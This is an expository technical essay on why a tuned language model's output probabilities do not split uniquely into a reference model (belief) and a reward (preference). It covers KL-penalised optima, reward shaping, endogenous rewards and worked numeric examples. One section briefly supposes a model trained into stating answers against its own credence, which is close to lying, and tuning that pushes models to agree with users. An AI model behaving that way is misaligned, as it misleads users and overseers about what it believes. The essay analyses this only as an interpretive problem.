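# Why a language model's output probabilities do not split uniquely into beliefs and preferences

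## Language model outputs as predictions and as choices

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers usually build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict human-written text. Afterwards, in a phase that now usually includes reinforcement learning, developers score the network's own outputs and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The finished model still returns probabilities, but it is no longer clear what they represent. They might reflect the model's estimates of what is likely, or they might reflect which outputs scored well in training, and the natural guess is that they reflect some of each. Decision theorists face a similar problem with human choices, which depend on both beliefs and preferences. The choices alone do not determine how much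 each contributed.

### From scores to probabilities

A model works with tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any input, its last layer produces one real number per token, the logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes every number positive and keeps their order, and then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write it with a parameter T, the sampling temperature, which the user sets:

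p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the logit of token k.

Suppose someone asks a tuned model whether a certain bridge opened before 1900, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with 0.3 and "unsure" with 0.1. (For simplicity, assume that these are the only answers and that each stands for every wording with the same meaning.) At temperature T = 1, logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce these probabilities, because their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1. Adding 10 to all three logits would change none of the probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Lowering T to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A user can therefore make the model look more or less sure without changing anything it has learned. Keeling and Street suggest that T = 1, the usual value in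 training, is the least arbitrary choice, and the figures below assume it.

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. The model's policy, written π(y|x), is the rule that gives the probability of every output y in every context x. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means an agent's rule for choosing actions.

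### Pretraining and tuning

Pretraining penalizes a model for each token of real text by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context in the text. A pretrained model's output is therefore a forecast about documents. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which a pretrained model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common in text. A model tuned on instructions replies that the capital is Paris.

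Reinforcement learning replaces the goal of matching text with a reward r(x,y), a number assigned to output y in context x. The reward may come from a second network that developers have fitted to human comparisons of answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a maths problem is correct. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that the reward applies to single outputs, not to distributions over them. A policy that only maximised the reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier saved copy of the same network. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the policy where the learned reward is still accurate and preserves some variety in the answers. Both the reward and the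 penalty affect the resulting policy. The controlled experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varied the starting model's distribution, the prompts and the reward, and each changed how often tuning reached its goal.

After tuning, a language model's outputs are poor forecasts of text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared tuned versions of the Llama 2 and OLMo models with the pretrained models they were built from on nine bodies of text. The tuned versions predicted the next token worse on all of them, including the chat transcripts that most resemble their tuning data, and further training on the target text did not close the gap. The tuned versions also concentrated far more probability on the top token, giving it an average of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own writing, compared with well under 0.7 for the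 pretrained models.

### Emission, forecast and credence

The 0.6 in the bridge example is a fact about the policy. It is the probability that this model outputs "yes" when given this question. Two other numbers are easy to mistake for it.

The probability a language model gives to "yes" can be read as a forecast that "yes" comes next in some body of text. For a pretrained model sampled at temperature 1, this forecast is by construction also the probability that the model outputs "yes". But text records the world unevenly. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. They also consider a population in which 80% say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are not sure. A perfect forecast of what these people would say gives "flat" a probability of 0.1, and a model that answered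 by sampling from that forecast would say the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten.

The other is a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition. Here the proposition is that the bridge opened before 1900. Keeling and Street take credences to be real mental states that, together with desires, explain what an agent does. They think it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences.

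A biased coin shows how a forecast of text, a choice of output and a credence can differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Writing about coin tosses may mention heads more often than that, so a model forecasting such text may give "heads" a probability well above 0.6. A model that must call the next toss and is rewarded for accuracy should say "heads" every time, an emission probability of 1, even though its credence in heads should still be 0.6. Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what researchers describe as overconfidence in tuned models is a category error, since training a policy to give the best answer does not train it to give that answer only as often as it is right. That seems correct when the reward is accuracy alone. When training also penalizes departures from the reference model, real policies end up somewhere between the forecast and always giving the best answer,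 which makes their probabilities harder to interpret than either extreme.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose computing a model's credence from its emission probabilities by dividing the probability of assent by the probability of assent plus dissent. In the running example, this gives 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Keeling and Street reject such rules because "unsure" also expresses an attitude to the proposition, so they see no good reason to discard its 0.1 and no obvious way to include it. They add that two wordings of the same question can produce different probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged answers such as "unsure" so that they can ask separately whether a model's hedges fit its credence. But they concede that their rule covers only the belief a model reveals in its answers, and fails for a model that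 can lie. That exception matters here because a reward for saying "yes" could produce such a model.

A pretrained model's output probabilities carry information about whether its answers are true. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was right. When pretrained models answered in a word or a sentence, the two agreed closely. Among questions where the largest group held 70% of the answers, it was right about 70% of the time. Their explanation is that if the share were 70% but accuracy only 60%, a simple adjustment could lower the model's prediction loss, and pretraining tends to find simple adjustments. Tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the match, and outsiders can seldom check how badly.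 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even a close match would not establish that a model has credences, since it could achieve the match by imitating a well-calibrated person.

### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

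The penalty in tuning is normally a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a policy π and a reference model q, in a fixed context x, it is the average log ratio of their probabilities, with outputs drawn from π:

KL(π‖q) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Tuning then aims to maximise

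J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖q)

where β, a positive number, is the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution in a few lines.

1. Put both terms under one sum: J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / q(y|x) ) ].
2. Take out −β and write r/β as log exp(r/β). This gives J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / ( q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ].
3. The inner denominator is positive but does not in general sum to one. Call its sum Z(x) = Σ_y q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution, π*(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).
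4. Substitute Z(x) π*(y|x) for that denominator. The result is J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when π equals π*. So the best policy is

**π(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)**

Z(x) is a normalising constant, one number per context, and does the same job as the denominator in softmax. β acts as a temperature: it sets how strongly differences in reward show up as differences in probability. (It belongs to training, unlike T, which a user can change afterwards.)

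Suppose the reference model answers the bridge question "yes" with probability 0.3, "no" with 0.6 and "unsure" with 0.1. Let β = 1, and let the reward be 0.69 for "yes", −0.69 for "no" and 0 for "unsure". The exponentials of these rewards are 2, ½ and 1, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These sum to one, so Z = 1, and the optimum is the policy of the running example. Its expected reward and its KL penalty are both 0.21, so its total score is 0. Staying at the reference model would score −0.21, and always saying "yes" would score −0.51. With β = 2 the reward has less effect, and "yes" and "no" each have a probability of about 0.45.

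This formula can be read as belief times preference, with q as the model's predictions before reward training and the exponential as the preference added by the reward. Korbak and co-authors interpret it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this reading, finding q would recover the belief part of a tuned model, and the usual candidate for q is the pretrained checkpoint.

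Some reasons for caution do not depend on the mathematics of the split. The formula describes a perfect optimum, which real training only approaches. In the standard recipe, the reference model has already been tuned on example answers. Lambert describes recipes in 2026 that use many rounds of training, or that train separate specialists and distil them into one model (Kimi K3 combines nine), so the final policy need not come from a single q and r. Hofweber and colleagues deny that a model with ordinary pretraining has beliefs at all, because its internal states are held to a standard of fitting the data, not of being true. On their view, tuning for truthfulness can turn such states into beliefs, which is close to the reverse of the idea that pretraining supplies the beliefs and tuning the preferences.

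### Belief or reward?

In the running example, the output probabilities do not show whether "yes" is likely because the model believes it or because saying it earned reward. The calculation above gives one possible history, in which the reference model favoured "no" and the reward reversed this. The same policy would result if the reference model had already given the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the reward had been equal for all three. Any other reference model could also lead to this policy, given a suitable reward.

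The difference matters greatly for judging honesty. Researchers who want honest models typically want a model's statements to match its internal state as well as the facts. If the reference probabilities are the model's credences, in the first history it mostly says "yes" while leaning towards "no", which is close to lying. In the second, its answers follow its credences, and if the bridge opened in 1910, it is mistaken. The remedies also differ, because better information would help with the mistake but would not remove a reward for saying the wrong thing.

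Such rewards are plausible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that tuning on human feedback can push models towards agreeing with the user, and that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Under such scoring, a probability of 0.1 on "unsure" might reflect real confidence in the other answers, or only that admitting doubt was never rewarded.

More samples would not help an observer decide between the two histories. They would only make the estimate of the 0.6 more precise, reducing its standard error from about 0.05 with 100 independent answers to about 0.005 with 10,000. Direct access to the model's probabilities would remove this statistical uncertainty entirely. The choice between the histories would still be underdetermined, because both predict every sample equally well even when the observer knows all three probabilities exactly.

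## Why any output distribution is optimal for some reward

Each of the two histories of the bridge answer paired a reference model with a reward. An observer can also leave out the reference model and treat the whole policy as optimal for some reward. This reading fits every policy, and the policy's probabilities are enough to compute the reward.

A Boltzmann policy chooses each output y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). It maximises expected reward plus β times entropy, where entropy, −Σ_y π(y) log π(y), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across outputs. Up to a constant, this objective equals the penalised one from the previous section when the reference model gives every output the same probability. Let π be any policy that gives every output a positive probability for a fixed prompt.

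1. Define r(y) = β log π(y).
2. Then exp(r(y)/β) = π(y).
3. These numbers already sum to one, so normalising them changes nothing. The Boltzmann policy for r is π itself.

Language models meet the condition on π, because the softmax of finite logits never returns exactly zero.

In the running example with β = 1, the rewards are −0.51 for "yes", −1.20 for "no" and −2.30 for "unsure". The policy's expected reward is −0.90 and its entropy is 0.90, for a total score of 0. Choosing among the three answers uniformly at random would score −0.24, and always saying "yes" would score −0.51. Every other policy scores lower than π by β times its KL divergence from π, so π is the only optimum. Adding the same number to all three rewards does not change the optimum. Adding 2.30 gives 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which are the running example's original logits. With β = 10, the rewards would be ten times as large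 and the optimal policy would be the same.

### A claim that no output can refute

Suppose a researcher claims that a tuned model maximises a reward in this sense, but does not state which reward. To refute the claim, a critic would have to find a distribution that no reward makes optimal, and none exists. If the model had answered "yes" with probability 0.1 and "unsure" with 0.6, the rewards for those two answers would simply trade places. If it had answered at random, the reward would be constant. The claim even holds for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with rewards of −0.51 for heads and −0.92 for tails. (The same trick works for other kinds of agent, such as a greedy one that always takes the best option, once an observer reads the reward off its choices.)

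The claim becomes testable when the researcher restricts the reward in advance. For example, the reward might depend only on which answer the model gives about the bridge, not on how the question is worded. Rewording the question should then not change the probabilities. Keeling and Street's observation that two wordings can produce different probabilities would count against that hypothesis, but not against the unrestricted claim, because an unrestricted reward r(x,y) can take different values for each prompt x. Such a reward has as many adjustable numbers as the policy, so working out its values on one prompt does not help predict the model's probabilities on another.

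### Rewards for single tokens

An answer usually takes several tokens, and a token's probability then depends on more than the reward for that token. For example, a model may begin with "Although" because of the sentence that can follow. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to this case by treating writing as a decision process. The state s is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is s with a appended. Each step has a reward r(s,a), and the process stops at an end-of-text token.

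The optimal soft Q-function, Q*(s,a), is the total future reward from choosing a in state s and continuing optimally, including the terms for entropy and the reference model. The soft value V*(s) combines the Q-values of all available tokens:

V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q*(s,a)/β)

This is a smoothed maximum, which approaches the largest Q-value as β shrinks. The optimal policy is a softmax of the Q-values, π*(a|s) = exp( (Q*(s,a) − V*(s)) / β ). The soft Bellman equation connects each step to the next. With a reference model q, it is

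Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log q(a|s) + V*(s′)

where V*(s′) is zero if the text has ended.

For a fixed q and β, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one. Given the rewards, we can compute every Q-value by working backwards from the final tokens, where V*(s′) is zero. Given the Q-values, we can compute V* and solve the equation for the reward, r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − β log q(a|s) − V*(s′).

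We can treat any language model's logits as Q-values, with β as the sampling temperature. The model's policy is the softmax of its logits, so it is optimal for those Q-values, and the last formula gives the reward. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though they add that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved. The argument does not depend on training, so even a network with random weights has a policy that is optimal for some reward.

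The policy does not determine a unique reward, even though the map between logits and rewards is one-to-one, because different logits can produce the same policy. Adding the same constant to all the logits in a given state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and the standard training loss depends on the logits only through those probabilities. The logits therefore have one free constant for every possible stretch of text.

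Suppose that after "yes" the model writes a full stop with probability 0.9 or an exclamation mark with probability 0.1. For simplicity, β = 1 and there is no reference term. If the logits equal the log-probabilities, V* is zero everywhere, and the rewards are −0.51 for "yes", −0.11 for the full stop and −2.30 for the exclamation mark. Adding 5 to both punctuation logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises V* after "yes" from 0 to 5. The reward for "yes" falls to −5.51, and the rewards for the full stop and exclamation mark rise to 4.89 and 2.70. The total reward for "yes" followed by a full stop is −0.62 in both cases.

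This is an example of potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function Φ of the text so far, with Φ equal to zero once the text has ended, and replace r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel over a complete answer, except for −Φ of the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. In the example, Φ was −5 after "yes" and zero elsewhere. Andrew Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that adding such terms does not change the optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it also does not change any preference between complete answers.

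Shaping matters to anyone who wants to know which words a model favours. Rafailov and colleagues put a false salary and a false job title into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They then computed a reward for each token from the log ratio between their trained model and its reference model, and the false words stood out. This is a natural way to assign the rewards, but a different Φ would move the penalty to a later token, such as the full stop, without changing the policy or any preference between summaries.

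### Utility and log-probability

The link between reward and log-probability is older than language models. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, start with a system that produces events with given probabilities and ask what utility function it could have. They impose three conditions:

- Utility is a real number.
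- Utility is additive, up to a constant. The utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of coffee plus the utility of a croissant given that one already has coffee.
- A more probable event has a higher utility than a less probable one.

They prove that if utility depends only on probability, the only form that satisfies all three is, in the notation used here, U = β log P + c, with β positive.

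The proof is short if the constant c is zero. Let f be the function that turns a probability into a utility. If n events in a row each have conditional probability p, their joint probability is pⁿ, so additivity gives f(pⁿ) = n f(p). For any two probabilities p and q below one, there is a whole number m for which pⁿ lies between q^m and q^(m+1). Because f preserves order, the ratios log p / log q and f(p) / f(q) must both lie between m/n and (m+1)/n. The width of that interval is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the ratios are equal and f is a multiple of the logarithm.

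Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, also converted desirabilities into probabilities. Exponentiating and normalising any finite list of desirabilities gives a probability distribution, with a different distribution for each temperature.

The result depends heavily on the condition that more probable events are more desirable. Ortega and Braun call this a teleological interpretation of probability, and nothing in the probabilities supports it over its opposite. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) adds an axiom for an adversary, who gives more probability to events with lower utility. Utility is still logarithmic in probability, but β becomes negative. For the same policy on the bridge question, this version makes "unsure" the most desirable answer and "yes" the least.

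The resulting utility also behaves oddly for combined events. The event "the model says yes or no" has probability 0.9, so its utility is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, which is higher than the utility of either answer alone. In ordinary decision theory, the utility of getting one of two outcomes lies between their separate utilities. Log-probability measures how expected an event is, and treating it as a measure of desirability requires a further assumption.

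Ortega and Braun derive that adding a new utility U to a system with initial probabilities P_i gives final probabilities proportional to P_i exp(U/β). This is the previous section's formula for the tuned policy, where the natural reading was belief times preference. Ortega and Braun instead convert the initial probabilities into a utility too and add the two utilities, so on this account the tuned model has two layers of preference and no belief part. In the first history of the bridge answer, the reference model's log-probabilities were −1.20, −0.51 and −2.30. Adding the rewards of 0.69, −0.69 and 0 gives −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, which are the rewards computed at the start of this section.

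Their framework separates beliefs from choices by who produces the next symbol. The system's probability for a symbol is a plausibility if the outside world produces it and a propensity if the system does. A language model uses one set of conditional probabilities for both. The probability it assigns to "yes" is a plausibility when a user types the word and a propensity when the model writes it.

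### Utility as a short description

Maximising expected utility is also equivalent to minimising the expected length of a description. The best code for a probability model p gives outcome x a code word of −log₂ p(x) bits, so likely outcomes have short code words. Take a utility function u over finitely many outcomes, and define p(x) as proportional to exp(u(x)). Any action that raises expected utility then lowers the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome. For example, someone who wants a house can use a code designed for a world that probably contains one. Under that code, a pile of lumber has a long description, and building the house replaces it with a state that has a short one. Because the goal is written as a probability model, its mathematical form alone cannot distinguish it from a prediction.

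One objection is that p depends on the scale of utility, which is arbitrary in decision theory. If the utilities of two outcomes differ by 0.001, p gives each a probability of about one half. Multiplying the utilities by 10,000 changes no choice between gambles, but it raises the better outcome's probability under p to 0.99995. Suppose action A brings about the better outcome 99% of the time and action B 50% of the time. An agent that minimises expected description length chooses A on either scale, but an agent that makes the distribution of outcomes as close as possible to p in KL divergence chooses B on the original scale and A on the larger one.

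A distribution therefore corresponds to a set of preferences together with a temperature. Likewise, a language model's policy determines only the ratio r/β, so an observer who does not know β cannot distinguish a mild preference at a low temperature from a strong one at a high temperature.

### The "endogenous reward"

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from this mathematics. It argues that every model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model, which it calls the endogenous reward, and that developers could use this in place of a reward model trained on human judgments.

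Their starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. One method looks for the Q-function that maximises the sum, over all the expert's actions, of

Q(s,a) − β log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s,a′)/β)

Each term is β times the log-probability that a softmax of Q gives to the expert's action. When the actions are tokens, maximising this sum is the same task as next-token prediction, so the logits of a trained model solve it. Li and colleagues then invert the soft Bellman equation, without a reference term, and obtain

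r̂(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The endogenous reward for a token is β times the token's log-probability, plus a shaping term. Over a complete answer, these rewards add up to β times the answer's log-probability, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. This is the reward from the three-step proof above with one particular choice of shaping. Every language model has such a reward because every policy does.

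To connect this reward with quality, Li and colleagues assume that an expert wrote the text, and that the expert's policy is optimal, with an entropy bonus, for an unknown true reward. Formally, this assumption is almost always satisfied, because any distribution of text is optimal for some reward. But it connects the reward with quality only if the true reward reflects something worth having, such as accuracy or helpfulness, which is doubtful for text from the open internet. In the population from the previous section, where 80% say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% say they are not sure, the recovered rewards are −0.22, −2.30 and −2.30. The false answer and the honest admission of doubt get the same reward because they are equally common.

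Li and colleagues concede that, even with the assumption, nobody could recover the true reward from complete knowledge of the expert's policy, because many rewards lead to the same policy. They prove a weaker result, that when two answers to the same prompt are compared, the preference probabilities implied by the endogenous reward differ from those implied by the true reward by at most βHε/2. Here H is the length of the answer in tokens, and ε is the largest gap between the model's log-probability and the expert's for any token in any context. Since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with β = 1, ε must be less than 0.002, a far smaller error than one could expect on rare tokens.

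They also compare the original model with a model trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. The bound on the shortfall grows with H² for the original model but only with H for the trained one. Both are worst-case bounds under the same assumption about experts, so they do not show that training helps in any given case. They point out that a second round of training would achieve nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward extracted from it.

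The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-trained reward models. On the hardest comparisons, however, the endogenous reward was right only 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. The model had also already been through instruction tuning, so its success is weak evidence about what pretraining alone provides. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They compared it only with the untrained base model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from this particular reward.

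*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims that the reward is unique. It accepts that rewards related by shaping lead to the same policy, but argues that the function Φ is anchored because softmax has to normalise its output at every step. It concludes that the endogenous reward is the unique reward of minimal norm, meaning the one whose values are smallest overall. The argument does not work as stated, because normalisation fixes the sum of the probabilities but leaves the constant in the logits free. In the punctuation example, adding 5 changed only the rewards.

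Choosing the reward with the smallest norm would single out one reward, but only by convention, and the result depends on which norm is used. For the bridge question, weighting the three answers equally gives rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Weighting them by how often the model gives them yields 0.39, −0.31 and −1.40. The reward for "no" changes sign even though the policy is the same, and neither set matches the log-probabilities.

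Chen and colleagues criticize the plain endogenous reward for measuring statistical likelihood rather than sound deduction, a fault they call mimetic bias. Their method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check on the final answer, and uses them to adjust the reward. With Qwen2.5-72B, the success rate on the MATH benchmark was 46.2% for the base model, 53.9% with the plain endogenous reward and 65.2% with their method. The check gives their method information about correctness that the model's probabilities do not contain.

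### Training on log-probability

In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to maximise log-probability on writing tasks and found a drift towards safe, predictable wording, which they call triviality bias. If log-probability measured quality, this training should have produced good text.

They prove the tendency for a single token. If the reward for token y is log π_s(y), where π_s is a fixed model, then a policy's expected reward is an average of these values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The policy maximizes this average by putting all its probability on the token that is most likely under π_s. π was optimal in the three-step proof only because the objective included entropy. Without that term, the best policy for the bridge question assigns probability 1 to "yes".

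A KL penalty reduces the collapse but does not prevent it. If π_s is both the source of the reward and the reference model, the optimal policy is proportional to π_s raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, this gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 on the bridge question, the same as sampling from π_s at a temperature of 0.5. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.001, which makes the power 1,001, so the optimal policy outputs "yes" almost every time. Real training moves toward this optimum but stops well short of it.

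In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a set of 20,000 writing samples. They then froze this model and used it to compute the reward for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on prompts from the other half. For each prompt, the policy generated eight texts, and each text's reward was its average log-probability per token under the frozen model. They added the dataset's reference text to each group of eight to raise the standard of comparison. Other language models graded the results, and the scores are averages over three runs.

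| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | Trained on log-probability | Trained with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Write | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| HelloBench, open questions | 73.7 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| HelloBench, text generation | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| WritingBench, literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |

Training on log-probability alone improved results on most benchmarks, so the signal has some value. But it lowered the score for text generation, and the policy's entropy fell steadily during training in both mathematics and writing. Lower entropy may even help in mathematics. If a model gets a problem right 60% of the time and its other attempts are scattered over many different errors, always giving its most likely answer makes it right every time. That could explain some of the gains that Li and colleagues report, even if the model has no hidden standard of quality.

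Wang and colleagues also checked whether log-probability identifies good writing. Three language models marked the best sentences in 10,000 generated texts. The marked sentences had a slightly lower average log-probability reward (−1.11) than the rest (−1.08). When the researchers selected the same number of top-scoring sentences from each text, they recovered only 20.7% of the marked ones.

Wang and colleagues' correction adds a term based on log(π_s/π_b), where π_s is the specialist model and π_b is the same model before it was fine-tuned on good writing. The term has less weight for tokens that are already very likely under the specialist. It rewards wording that is more likely under the specialist than under the general model, and with it, recovery of the marked sentences rose to 35.8%. But when they removed the log-probability and kept only the correction, the LongBench-Write score dropped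 to 76.2, below the 83.1 that the model had reached before any reinforcement learning.

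## Why a policy can be divided by any reference model

Wang and colleagues corrected their reward with the log ratio between a specialist model and the general model they had trained it from. Such a log ratio exists for any two models with the same possible outputs, related or not, and is always a reward that turns one model into the other. An observer can therefore treat almost any distribution as the belief part of a tuned model and find a matching preference part.

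Take a policy π, a distribution q that gives every output some probability, a positive β and, for each prompt x, any constant c(x).

1. Define r(x,y) = β log[ π(y|x) / q(y|x) ] + c(x).
2. Then q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = π(y|x) exp(c(x)/β).
3. Since π sums to one, these numbers sum to Z(x) = exp(c(x)/β). Dividing by Z(x) leaves π(y|x).

So π is the optimal policy for the reward r with a KL penalty for moving away from q. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states that π and q must give positive probability to the same outputs and that Z(x) must be finite, which step 3 guarantees here. No step depends on how anyone trained the model. The reference could be an earlier checkpoint, another company's model or a list of random positive numbers that sum to one.

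Researchers already use different kinds of reference models. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) treats a fine-tuned model as optimal for a reward given by its log ratio to the pretrained model. It attributes the knowledge from pretraining to the reference and the effects of fine-tuning to the reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) builds an implicit reward from the differences in log-probability between the Llama and Gemma base models, although neither is a tuned version of the other. The resulting scores show the same value biases as reward models built on those bases. A log ratio can therefore contain information about how two models differ even when there is no reason to treat one model as the other's beliefs.

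### The family of splits

Suppose that q and r form a split of π. Choose any function g(x,y), add it to the reward, and compensate in the reference:

**r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + g(x,y)**

**q′(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(−g(x,y)/β) / N(x)**

N(x) makes q′ sum to one. In the product q′ exp(r′/β), the two exponentials of g cancel, so the policy is unchanged. This rule generates every split of π with the same β. If q′ and r′ are any other such split, set g = r′ − r. Both splits produce π, so q′ must be proportional to q exp(−g/β).

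The rule also preserves the training objective up to a constant. For any policy, it raises the expected reward by the average of g, and it raises the KL penalty by the same amount plus β log N(x), which depends only on the prompt. Two training runs that followed the exact gradients of the two objectives from the same starting point would therefore pass through the same policies. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the special case g = β log q, which moves the whole reference model into the reward and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

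Because g is arbitrary, any reward can serve as the preference part. In the running example, π gives "yes", "no" and "unsure" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose β = 1 and the reward is 3 for "unsure" and 0 for the other two answers. The matching reference is then (0.663, 0.331, 0.006). Under this split, the model has a strong preference for "unsure" but rarely gives that answer because its probability under the reference is only 0.006.

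A policy over n possible outputs has n − 1 independent numbers. A split has 2n, with n − 1 for q, n for the reward and one for β, so n + 1 remain free once the policy is known. For the bridge question, the policy has two independent numbers and a split has six. The four free ones are two for q, one for the constant and one for β.

Choosing q and β fixes every difference in reward between answers to the same prompt. It leaves c(x) free, so rewards for answers to different prompts still cannot be compared. Knowing q but not β is enough to determine the differences within each prompt up to a common scale factor.

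When a model writes token by token, the constant becomes a function of all the text so far, as in the shaping examples of the previous section. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, without a reference model, every reward compatible with a policy is a multiple of log π plus such shaping terms. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* points out that these terms no longer cancel over a complete text when an agent's environment responds unpredictably, as a web search might. For such an agent, even knowing q and β does not determine the total reward of a completed task.

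### Three reference models for one policy

The table gives the implicit rewards for the bridge question with β = 1 and the constant set to zero.

| Reference model (yes, no, unsure) | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" | Reward for "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.59 | −0.11 | −1.20 |
| The policy itself (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning to "yes" (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.29 | 1.10 | 0 |

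With the uniform reference, the belief part gives every answer the same probability, so the preference part accounts for all the differences in the model's probabilities. If the policy is its own reference, there is no preference part. With the reference that leans to "yes", the preference part favours "no" most, although the model outputs "yes" twice as often. The transformation rule converts one row into another. Going from the uniform reference to the one that leans to "yes" requires g to be −0.88, 1.20 and 1.20 for the three answers. The exponentials of −g are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and multiplying each by ⅓ gives the new reference probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

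All three splits reproduce this model exactly, but they give different results if someone moves the reward to another model. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes a technique for this, which takes the log ratio between a tuned model and its pretrained version and applies it to a different pretrained model. Suppose the new model gives all three answers equal probability. The reward from the uniform reference would make it say "yes" 60% of the time. The zero reward would leave it unchanged. The reward from the reference that leans to "yes" would produce probabilities of 0.16, 0.63 and 0.21, so the new model would mostly say "no".

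Korbak and co-authors set out a Bayesian interpretation of tuning in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, considers the case where this interpretation is literally true, so a single joint distribution contains both the outputs and a signal z, and tuning means conditioning on z. The log ratio must then equal the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much z raises or lowers the probability of each output. Even under this strict assumption, Ortega finds that the rewards are fixed only up to a constant for each context.

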